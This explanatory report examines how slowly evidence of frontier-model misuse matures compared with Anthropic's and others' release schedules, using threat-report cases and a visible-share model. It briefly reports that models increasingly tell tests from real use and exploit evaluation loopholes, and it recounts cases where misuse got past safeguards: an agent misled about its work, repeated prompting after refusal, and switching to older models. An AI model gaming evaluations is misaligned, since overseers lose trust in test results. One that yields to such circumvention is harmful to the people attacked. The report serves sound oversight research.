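# The mismatch between evidence of AI misuse and the release cycle of frontier models

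## How frontier models are tested, released and replaced

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, writing a computer program, answering a chemistry question or, with the right tools, operating a computer over many steps with little supervision. A fairly small number of companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the busiest now release a new one every few weeks or months. Some people use the models to do harm, and a developer or outside investigator often needs months to notice a case, work out what happened and publish an account. By then the developer may already be selling a newer model, and readers have to judge how far a finding about the old model applies to the new one.

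Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, a very large neural network learns patterns from text and other data, as an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections (its "weights") to reduce prediction errors. In post-training, the developer refines the network for particular tasks and trains it to decline certain requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, with nominees from over 30 countries. The report also found that since January 2025 improvement has come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, rather than from size alone. This probably helps to explain the frequent releases, since a developer can improve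 an existing network without paying for a new one.

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause or attempt harm. Bengio and colleagues separate it from malfunctions, such as fabricated information, and from systemic effects, such as lost jobs. They count scams, fraud, blackmail, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons as malicious use. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams and fraud are, and the concern about weapons rests largely on tests and modelling. The most concrete cases are cyberattacks. In August 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), attackers misled the coding agent Cursor about the nature of its work and used it against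 seven companies.

### What developers test and publish

Testing for misuse starts with a threat model, a specific account of who could use an AI model to cause what harm, and by what steps. The developer uses it to design capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help with the steps that matter, for instance by finding software flaws or correcting a laboratory procedure. The developer also tests its safeguards, the measures that prevent or detect misuse. These include classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them), limits on access, and account bans.

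Developers record this work in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities call for which protections. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model. A threat report describes real misuse that a developer has detected and disrupted, and it often appears months after the event.

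Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in the usual way on 30 June 2026. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) summarised the safety results in a few lines and referred readers to a system card for the full evaluations. It reported that Sonnet 5 showed less undesirable behaviour than Sonnet 4.6 and was much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than the current Opus models. Because both results are comparisons with models already on the market, they are reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic knows how people have been misusing those models. Sonnet 4.6 had been out for 133 days at the time.

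Developers release a model together with its safeguards, and they can release the same model with different ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Safeguards also change between versions. Mediasat reported Anthropic figures showing about 55% fewer blocked requests on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1. The drop could come from more precise classifiers or more permissive ones. Either way, a finding about how someone got past the safeguards on 5.1 would need to be rechecked on 5.2.

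According to Bengio and colleagues, results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get harmful output. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, but released them with additional safeguards. Such decisions depend heavily on what developers learn after release.

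### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

There is good evidence that AI capabilities are improving quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. Among older models, which answer directly, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models that work through intermediate steps before they answer, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

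The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the other half of the dilemma. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and it came out in February 2026, a short delay for a synthesis of this size. In that same month, according to Epoch AI's dates, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the end of that month, the report's evidence predated the latest models from three leading developers.

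How serious the dilemma is depends on how long a model stays current compared with how long the evidence takes to become available. The release record shows fairly precisely how long models stay current.

### One developer's year

Anthropic is a convenient case because its release dates are easy to check. Epoch AI lists them up to August 2026, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) cover later launches. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* provides an indirect check. It lists the date before which Anthropic promises not to retire each current model, and for every model released in 2026 that date is exactly one year after release. The table runs from Opus 4.5 to the newest release on that list in early December 2026. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small lines, and Fable and Mythos rank above Opus.

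| Release date | Model | Days since Anthropic's previous release | Days since the previous model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | – | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 73 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 141 |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 | 70 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 42 |
| No release date on Anthropic's list | Mythos Preview | – | – |
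| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | 133 |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 | 57 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | 84 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 60 |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 90 |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 357 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 | 69 |

Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, the day Mythos 5 appeared. Because its release date is missing, the intervals leave it out.

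The interval between releases depends on which models are counted. Over these 350 days, the median interval between Anthropic's releases was 22.5 days, or 43.5 days without the medium and small models. Opus customers got a replacement about every 60 days, while Haiku customers waited almost a year. The pace has not quickened steadily, since the shortest Opus interval, 42 days, was in the spring.

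The record of past releases is also not a safe guide to 2027. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of about six weeks, but press accounts differ on when it falls. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* places it before the pre-training of the next generation, while Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp* places it before public release.

### Counting releases across developers

OpenAI's schedule looks much like Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The gaps between the numbered versions were 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 and 77 days, with a median of 52.5 days. Releases are also close together across the industry, with Epoch AI listing twelve models from eight developers for July 2026 alone.

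Another measure of turnover is how long a model keeps the top score. GPT-4 led the index from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it 352 days later. Epoch AI lists thirteen successive leaders from September 2024 to June 2026, with a median gap of 52 days between one and the next. That is much faster than in 2023, but most of the change had already happened by early 2024, when three new leaders arrived at intervals of 34 to 40 days. The margin between leaders can also be very small. Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. Ten of the thirteen leaders came from OpenAI, so it often beat its own model. Globaia, which charts the same index, found that the record passed from one developer to another only 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026, or about once every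 111 days.

It is less clear whether developers in general are speeding up. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested business-school professor Ethan Mollick's claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their releases. It counted distinct flagship models and major new versions, but not point releases or minor checkpoints. In the four quarters to June 2026, Anthropic had six such releases, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. By this count, Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's rate was level until a burst in 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's declined.

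These results are sensitive to the counting rule, and one looks wrong. The count includes no Meta model after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists a new one, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, ten weeks before the analysis appeared. With Muse Spark included, Meta's count would no longer be zero, though one release would not make Meta an accelerating developer. Epoch AI also lists nine Anthropic models in the period for which SwiftAlerts counted six.

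Whether Google's frontier releases were slowing down or speeding up depends on whether its Flash models count as frontier. As of mid-August 2026, Google had not released a new Pro model, nominally its flagship, since Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. It released its cheaper Flash models in December 2025 and in May, July and August 2026, at intervals of 153, 63 and 23 days. On capability, Flash models should count as frontier, because Gemini 3.7 Flash scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's index.

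At the other extreme, Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counted every public language model from ten large developers and found one release every 17.4 days in 2023 and one every 4.3 days in 2025. These figures are rough because software compiled them from online trackers and nobody reviewed them. The same paper also counted only the models that took the lead on a benchmark index. The average gap between those models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. A similar average for the models that led Epoch AI's index was about 48 days at the end of 2025, three times as long, because the two indexes rank models differently.

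| What counts as a release | Period | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any public language model from ten developers (Keenable) | 2025 | 4.3 days (mean) |
| Any new Claude model | November 2025 to November 2026 | 22.5 days (median) |
| A new Claude model of the Opus class or above | November 2025 to November 2026 | 43.5 days (median) |
| A new top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | September 2024 to June 2026 | 52 days (median) |
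| A new numbered version in OpenAI's GPT-5 series | August 2025 to July 2026 | 52.5 days (median) |
| A new Opus model | November 2025 to September 2026 | 60 days (median) |
| A change in which developer holds the top score (Globaia) | March 2023 to November 2026 | 111 days (mean) |

The rows that track successors are the most useful for evidence of misuse. A successor is a later model from the same developer that takes over some or all of an earlier model's uses. Customers tend to move to newer models from the same developer, and a finding about the old model would have to appear in that developer's next system card. By this definition, Anthropic and OpenAI release a successor about every two months. The count of all releases is a better indicator of the workload of outside evaluators, who have to decide which models to examine.

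### Superseded models stay in service

Developers rarely switch off an old model when they release a new one. Anthropic sorts its models into four states. An active model has full support. A legacy model receives no further updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic advises against using it, names a replacement and sets a retirement date, with at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Requests to a retired model fail. A model can have several successors and still be active, so "superseded" is not one of the states.

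In early December 2026 the list had sixteen active models and two deprecated ones that still worked. Among the active models was Opus 4.6, which by then had four successors in its own line. Five models whose retirement dates are known show the usual course:

| Model | Released | First successor | Days until superseded | Retirement | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
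| Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 130 | 15 June 2026 | 389 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 111 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 | 141 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 22 January 2027 | 424 |

Each of these models spends between 67% and 83% of its service life superseded by a newer model. If a harmful use of Opus 4.5 on its launch day took a full year to discover, the model would still be on sale, but it would have five successors and two months of service left.

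The dates also apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement schedules. Developers cannot withdraw open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run them independently. Keenable confirmed 61 of its 223 models as open-weight and treats that as a minimum.

New products also still use older models. Fable 5 may pass requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity or biology to the older Opus 4.8. Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5.2 likewise passes blocked requests to an earlier Opus model. Since July 2026, 9to5Mac reported, customers who build on Anthropic's API have been able to choose the same kind of automatic rerouting for Opus 5 and Fable 5. The older model therefore receives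 requests that classifiers have already flagged as risky. Many of them will be harmless, but a late discovery about the misuse of Opus 4.8 would be directly relevant to how the newest product handles its most sensitive requests.

New safeguards do not automatically reach old models. Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, was the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against a narrow set of high-risk cybersecurity requests, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, was still active two months later. Anyone the new safeguards blocked could go back to Haiku 4.5, though it is less capable.

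Retiring a model makes evidence of its misuse harder to study. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It preserves the weights of its retired models and has continued to offer access to one of them, Opus 3. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer run continuing or comparative studies on the others. An outside investigator who learns of a misuse case after the model's retirement cannot repeat the requests on that model, and has to rely on the developer's records or test a successor.

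## Why evidence of misuse takes months to mature

The evidence delay is the time from a harmful use of a model to the point where a finding about it can inform a decision, such as changing a safeguard or launching a successor. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share what they learned. Detection itself comes only after a first harmful use and enough further activity to stand out from ordinary traffic. The steps overlap, since a developer can ban an account before it knows who owns it.

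Many of the examples below come from Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), which covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The activity fell into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly using one model's answers to train a rival model). It involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, which had been available for only a few months.

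Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its report. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) points out that the report also gave no overall figures for misuse. The dates therefore show how long particular cases took but not how long an average case takes. Most of the accounts also rely on Anthropic's own claims. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), for instance, presented the claims about distillation by the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek as allegations.

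### From first use to detection

A first harmful request often looks like ordinary work. One Russian buyer used Claude to source equipment for defence customers while avoiding European trade controls, but each request was for an everyday quotation, tender document or supplier search. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake dating profiles, with instructions that read like those of any companion app. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these profiles talked to at least 25,000 people, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Misuse is even harder to recognise in biology, because a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous may ask the same question.

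A developer would notice such patterns sooner if it looked at requests together, but only if it keeps the conversations. Some customers use services with "zero data retention", which leave the developer no stored record. One group of virologists in Anthropic's report reached Claude partly through such a service. Anthropic concluded that it needs at least basic data retention to identify this kind of misuse.

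How quickly misuse stands out depends partly on its volume. In the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, the AI made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, according to Fortune (2025). By contrast, a small group of freelancers in Russia opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began using Claude to write software for an armed drone swarm only in mid-May. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to them did only ordinary freelance work.

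Other people spread their activity thinly or hide it among someone else's. One person working alone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, so the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Anthropic now tries to trace clusters of suspicious accounts to one organisation, and it can require users to verify their identity. Both measures should shorten this step, but they also mean collecting more information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

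When a classifier recognises a request, detection can be immediate. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that a military research institute was to carry out. The research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Other cases came to light only because someone outside the company noticed them. A tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya.

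Developers can also search past records. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Regular reviews like this would limit how long a case could stay hidden, at least for activity that investigators know to look for.

### Investigation, attribution and bans

Investigators can work quickly on an urgent case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes ten days spent mapping GTG-1002, which had targeted roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic also began and finished its initial chikungunya investigation within May 2026.

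Cases take longer when the harm happens where the developer cannot see it. Anthropic cannot track an influence operation once the material leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and data from other platforms to learn what happens next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. In those cases, no single developer holds all the evidence. Standing agreements to share data between developers and platforms would reduce the time needed to assemble it.

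Investigators also have to judge how much the model helped, which Anthropic calls "uplift". For cyber operations, Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth that AI added. In one biology case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. After examining the exchanges in detail, Anthropic estimated that Claude had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Biologists on the investigating team would speed up such judgements, but some questions may stay open. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

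Investigators may never fully establish who was behind a case of misuse. A Chinese-speaking operator used Claude to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters there, and Anthropic assessed with only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Anthropic also could not tie whoever wrote a Chinese anti-torpedo weapons proposal to any specific entity.

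However, most of the decisions that follow do not require identifying who was responsible. Anthropic banned accounts in both cases, and it published the biology cases without naming institutions or countries. A developer that published before settling attribution would save time and still report what people tried to do and how the safeguards responded, which are the most useful parts for the next model.

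Banning accounts is quick but often does not end the activity. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during the ten days. An early ban also cuts off activity that investigators could still learn from. In the chikungunya case, the people behind the platform the virologists were using regained access to Claude within days of the ban. Anthropic then learned from their later activity that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

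In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant from Claude stopped the design work but left the platform in place.

### Changing the safeguards

Developers can make some changes quickly. By the time GTG-1002 became public, about two months after Anthropic detected it, the company had upgraded its detection systems and developed classifiers to flag similar attacks, as Fortune reported.

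Other changes take longer. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. In its September report, at least 72 days later, the company said it was still "implementing mitigations". In one case linked to Chinese police and state security, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic said it was using findings from these cases in new safeguards and in model training. Most customers probably get a training change only when a new model is released, so the release schedule sets the minimum delay for those changes.

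Some findings also show that a classifier is the wrong tool. Two researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins that could lead to medicines or poisons. The biology classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons. A broader classifier would block legitimate drug research, and Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. Setting up a vetting programme takes much longer than adjusting a classifier.

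Developers could save time by keeping classifiers separate from the model, so they can update the classifiers between releases. They could also test each new version against records of past misuse and of harmless requests.

### The schedule of threat reports

Publication adds to the delay because developers collect cases and publish them in batches. Anthropic (2025) said in its August report that it planned to release such reports regularly.

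| Developer | Report published | Time since that developer's previous report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | about 4 months |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | about 4 months |
| OpenAI | 25 February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | about 5 months |
| Anthropic | November 2025 (public by the 14th) | about 3 months |
| Anthropic | 10 September 2026 | about 10 months |

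The table's OpenAI rows end in February 2026 and its Anthropic rows in September 2026. The table omits Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure about distillation because that disclosure covered only one kind of misuse. Anthropic's November 2025 report covered one campaign, GTG-1002, so for more than a year after August 2025 the company published no threat report covering a range of misuse.

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. A case disrupted on 1 December would have been published 283 days later, and one disrupted on 31 August only 10 days later. If the disruptions were spread evenly over the period, the average delay was about 147 days. That is more than twice the roughly 60 days between Opus models, and it does not include the time Anthropic needed to find the cases.

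Some of the delay is justified, because developers may need to warn victims, protect open investigations and remove details that would help other attackers. But Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case separately about two months after detecting it, so it could probably have published some of the later cases sooner.

### Which models the findings concern

Between the start of December 2025 and 10 September 2026, Anthropic released new models on eight dates, not counting Mythos Preview. Readers need to know which model version was involved to count how many of those releases a finding doesn't cover, but Anthropic names the version in only a few cases. For most of the cyber operations, it says only that they involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

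| Case | When | Model | Successors in the same line by 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu research | Found in May 2026 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 |
| Bird flu research | Found in May 2026 | Haiku 4.5 | None |
| Distillation attributed to Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
| Distillation attributed to Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
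| Distillation attributed to Zhipu | June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Grant application on poxviruses | After 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | None |

The dates for Alibaba are the period over which Anthropic counted the exchanges.

By the time the bird flu case became public, Anthropic had released three successors to Sonnet 4 and had retired the model 87 days earlier. The same researcher's work on Haiku 4.5 was still relevant to a current product, because Haiku 5.5 did not appear until 7 October. Anthropic published both findings on the same day, so the difference comes from how often it updates each model line.

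The Opus 5 case is the quickest in the table. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used the model to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, so the case was published at most 48 days after the use. Opus 5 remained the newest Opus model for only 12 days after publication, until Opus 5.5 replaced it on 22 September.

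Safeguards on newer models may also push misuse towards older ones. Anthropic's classifiers limited the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest class of models. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, gave up, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Evidence about an older model may therefore show what people do now when the latest model refuses to help them.

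The longest dated delay concerns about 70 fake news websites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The report appeared 364 days later, and Anthropic released new models on eleven dates in between. Because the report covers activity disrupted from December 2025, the ban would have come at least 81 days after the articles appeared. The September date may refer only to their publication, so Anthropic may have noticed them later, but the public still learned of Claude's role about a year after they appeared.

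### How long an operation can run

GTG-20006 was a Russian espionage operation against government, military and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations. The operators used AI at every stage. When a security product recognised one of their hacking tools, their AI agents altered the tool until it went undetected. These alterations probably slow the gathering of evidence, because defenders often find victims by searching for tools they already know.

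One reported figure for the length of the operation is 130 days, but the text of Anthropic's report gives no start date, end date or duration. The best independent check is Microsoft (2026), which published its own investigation on 31 July. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2945 and considers it part of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft, the group had been running AI-assisted operations since February 2026 and redirecting users of hotel Wi-Fi networks since early May. The intrusions were still going on when Microsoft published.

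These dates mean the operation had lasted 153 to 180 days by 31 July. A 130-day period starting in February would have ended between 11 June and 8 July. The figure could therefore describe how long the group used Claude before Anthropic banned it, but it is too short for the whole operation. It is also too long for the hotel campaign alone, because only about 122 days passed between the start of May and the end of August, when Anthropic's coverage stops.

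Microsoft's dates refer to AI in general, and Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so some of the activity may have involved models from companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic has not published the date it first noticed the group.

An operation this long can easily continue after the model it started with has been superseded. From the end of February to 31 July, Anthropic released new models on five dates, and three of those releases were Opus models. If the operators moved to newer versions as they appeared, a finding about the operation would apply to several models. Investigators would have to work out which version did what before the developer could say whether a successor had made the attackers more effective.

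### Who knows, and when

So far the delay has run to publication, but developers, their partners and the public learn about a case at different times. Three cases have dates for each group:

| Case | Developer knew | Partners or governments knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | By 14 November 2025 |
| Chikungunya research | May 2026 | May 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
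| GTG-20006 | By 31 July 2026 | By 31 July 2026 | July 2026 for the hacking campaign, 10 September 2026 for the use of Claude |

These cases support the objection that the developer often knows about misuse almost at once, and that the mismatch with the release schedule is mainly a problem for outsiders. GTG-1002 is the clearest example. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September 2025, the month Anthropic detected it. The ten days of mapping ended around 25 September, shortly before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on the 29th, so Anthropic could at least have taken its findings into account for that launch. Outside evaluators who assessed Sonnet 4.5, or Haiku 4.5 in October, did not know about the campaign.

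Anthropic also caught the profiling platform for Iran and the Gulf at the pilot stage and disrupted several influence campaigns before they found a real audience. A developer is well placed to catch operations early because it can see people planning and writing material that a social media company sees only after it circulates.

However, these examples are all cases that Anthropic found. A case that takes a year to notice is much less likely to be in the report than one that takes a week, so the published cases probably make detection look faster than it is. Even in the published cases, Anthropic was sometimes slow. People working for Russian state media used Claude to produce propaganda, and one of them spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's election on 28 September 2025. If Anthropic disrupted that work within the period its report covers, it did so at least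 64 days after the vote.

Understanding a case also takes longer than detecting it. When the classifier blocked the chikungunya request, Anthropic knew that someone had asked for dangerous help. It learned only through further investigation that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of researchers and was designed to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude refused. A team preparing a system card needs these details, and may not have them even when its own company detected the case.

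A developer also can't directly see misuse of other companies' models. In its post on GTG-1002, Anthropic noted that it could see only the use of Claude, though it thought the pattern probably held for other frontier models. The company whose model received the biology questions that Claude refused could not have known about the refusals from its own records. Anthropic told the affected AI developers and government authorities in May. Without such a warning, they would have had to wait until September to find out, as the public did.

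Outsiders sometimes know about a group's activities before the AI developer does. The journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the company S2T in February 2023, more than three years before Anthropic banned an account that it linked to the same company. Microsoft published its findings on the hotel campaign 41 days before Anthropic described the group's use of Claude.

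The objection therefore holds for noisy attacks and requests that a classifier can recognise. It is much weaker for slow operations and for research with both peaceful and harmful uses, where even the developer may need months to gather evidence. In those cases, the mismatch affects both the developer's release decisions and outsiders' judgements of them.

Outsiders still wait the longest for evidence of misuse, and the developer largely controls how long. Martin reported that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing these findings unless someone encourages or requires them to. Press coverage tends to focus on the harm done with a model, so a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results can look worse than one that does neither.

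## How much misuse can have surfaced when the successor ships

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much misuse of a model can have surfaced by the time its successor is released. The assumptions are illustrative because developers publish too few dates for outsiders to measure the real delays.

### The age of the cases in a threat report

If a threat report covers a window of W days and appears L days after the window closes, the developer disrupted the cases in it between L and W + L days before publication. If it disrupted them at a steady rate, the average is W/2 + L days.

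For Anthropic's September 2026 report, W is 274 days and L is 10, which gives the average of 147 days mentioned earlier. Counting back from 10 September, the average disruption falls on 16 April, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Anthropic released new models on five more dates before the report came out.

Almost all of this age comes from the length of the window. Publishing on the day the window closed would have reduced the age by 10 days, whereas splitting the window between two reports would have reduced it by almost 70. After publication, the average age of the cases rises by a day every day until the next report. If a developer reports on back-to-back windows of the same length, the age averages W + L over the whole cycle. With Anthropic's figures, someone who consulted the latest report on a random day would be reading about cases 284 days old on average.

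The steady rate of disruptions is a guess. If disruptions had doubled every 90 days, their average age at publication would drop to 102 days, and four release dates would fall between the average disruption and the report. But the window covers the dates of the disruptions, and the misuse began earlier. If a typical operation ran for 60 days before Anthropic banned it, the average one began in mid-February, seven release dates before publication. Sixty days is within the range of the published cases, since the French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month and GTG-20006 for at least five months.

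### The visible share

The age formula covers only the cases in a report. Judging a model also means allowing for cases that nobody has found yet. The visible share is the fraction of misuse cases already begun on a model that someone has found and confirmed by a given date. It needs two illustrative assumptions:

- Cases begin at a constant rate from the day of release.
- The delay before a case surfaces follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days. This means a hidden case has the same chance of surfacing each day, however long it has been hidden.

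With a mean of 90 days, half of all cases surface within 62 days, but about one in seven takes more than 180. A case that began u days ago has surfaced with probability 1 − e^(−u/m). Averaging this over every starting day since release gives the visible share T days after release:

Visible share = 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

With m = 90, the visible share is about 27% after 60 days and 57% after 180 days. It reaches 80% only after about 447 days, and none of the five Claude models with known retirement dates stays in service that long. The table applies the formula to the gaps between Anthropic's releases.

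| Succession | Days between releases | Visible share, mean delay 30 days | Visible share, mean delay 90 days | Visible share, mean delay 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 42 | 46% | 20% | 11% |
| Typical Opus model to the next | 60 | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 84 | 66% | 35% | 20% |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 133 | 78% | 48% | 29% |
| Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | 357 | 92% | 75% | 57% |

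The mean delay to use depends on whether the estimate is of what the developer can see or what the public can see. A developer's average could be well under 90 days for some kinds of misuse. For the public, the September report suggests a mean of at least 147 days, which would make the visible share at most 18% after 60 days. For a developer to see 80% of cases by the time a typical Opus successor ships, it would need a mean delay of about 12 days.

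The exponential curve probably overstates the visible share in the early weeks, because even a quick investigation takes some time. If every case took exactly 90 days to surface, the visible share would be zero after 60 days, 50% after 180 days and 75% after a year. The one-year figure is almost the same as with the exponential curve, so the shape of the delays matters a great deal when a successor ships after two months but hardly at all after a year.

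Evidence about a model also keeps arriving after its successor ships. Suppose everyone had stopped using Fable 5 when Fable 5.1 replaced it after 84 days. With a mean delay of 90 days, 35% of Fable 5 misuse would have been visible on that day and 78% would have been visible 96 days later.

### What a clean record proves

If a developer has found no misuse of a model, the visible share determines how reassuring that is. If cases arise independently, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding none is e^(−x), where x is the expected number found. That chance drops to 5% when x is about 3. With full visibility, finding no misuse therefore rules out more than about 3 expected cases at 95% confidence.

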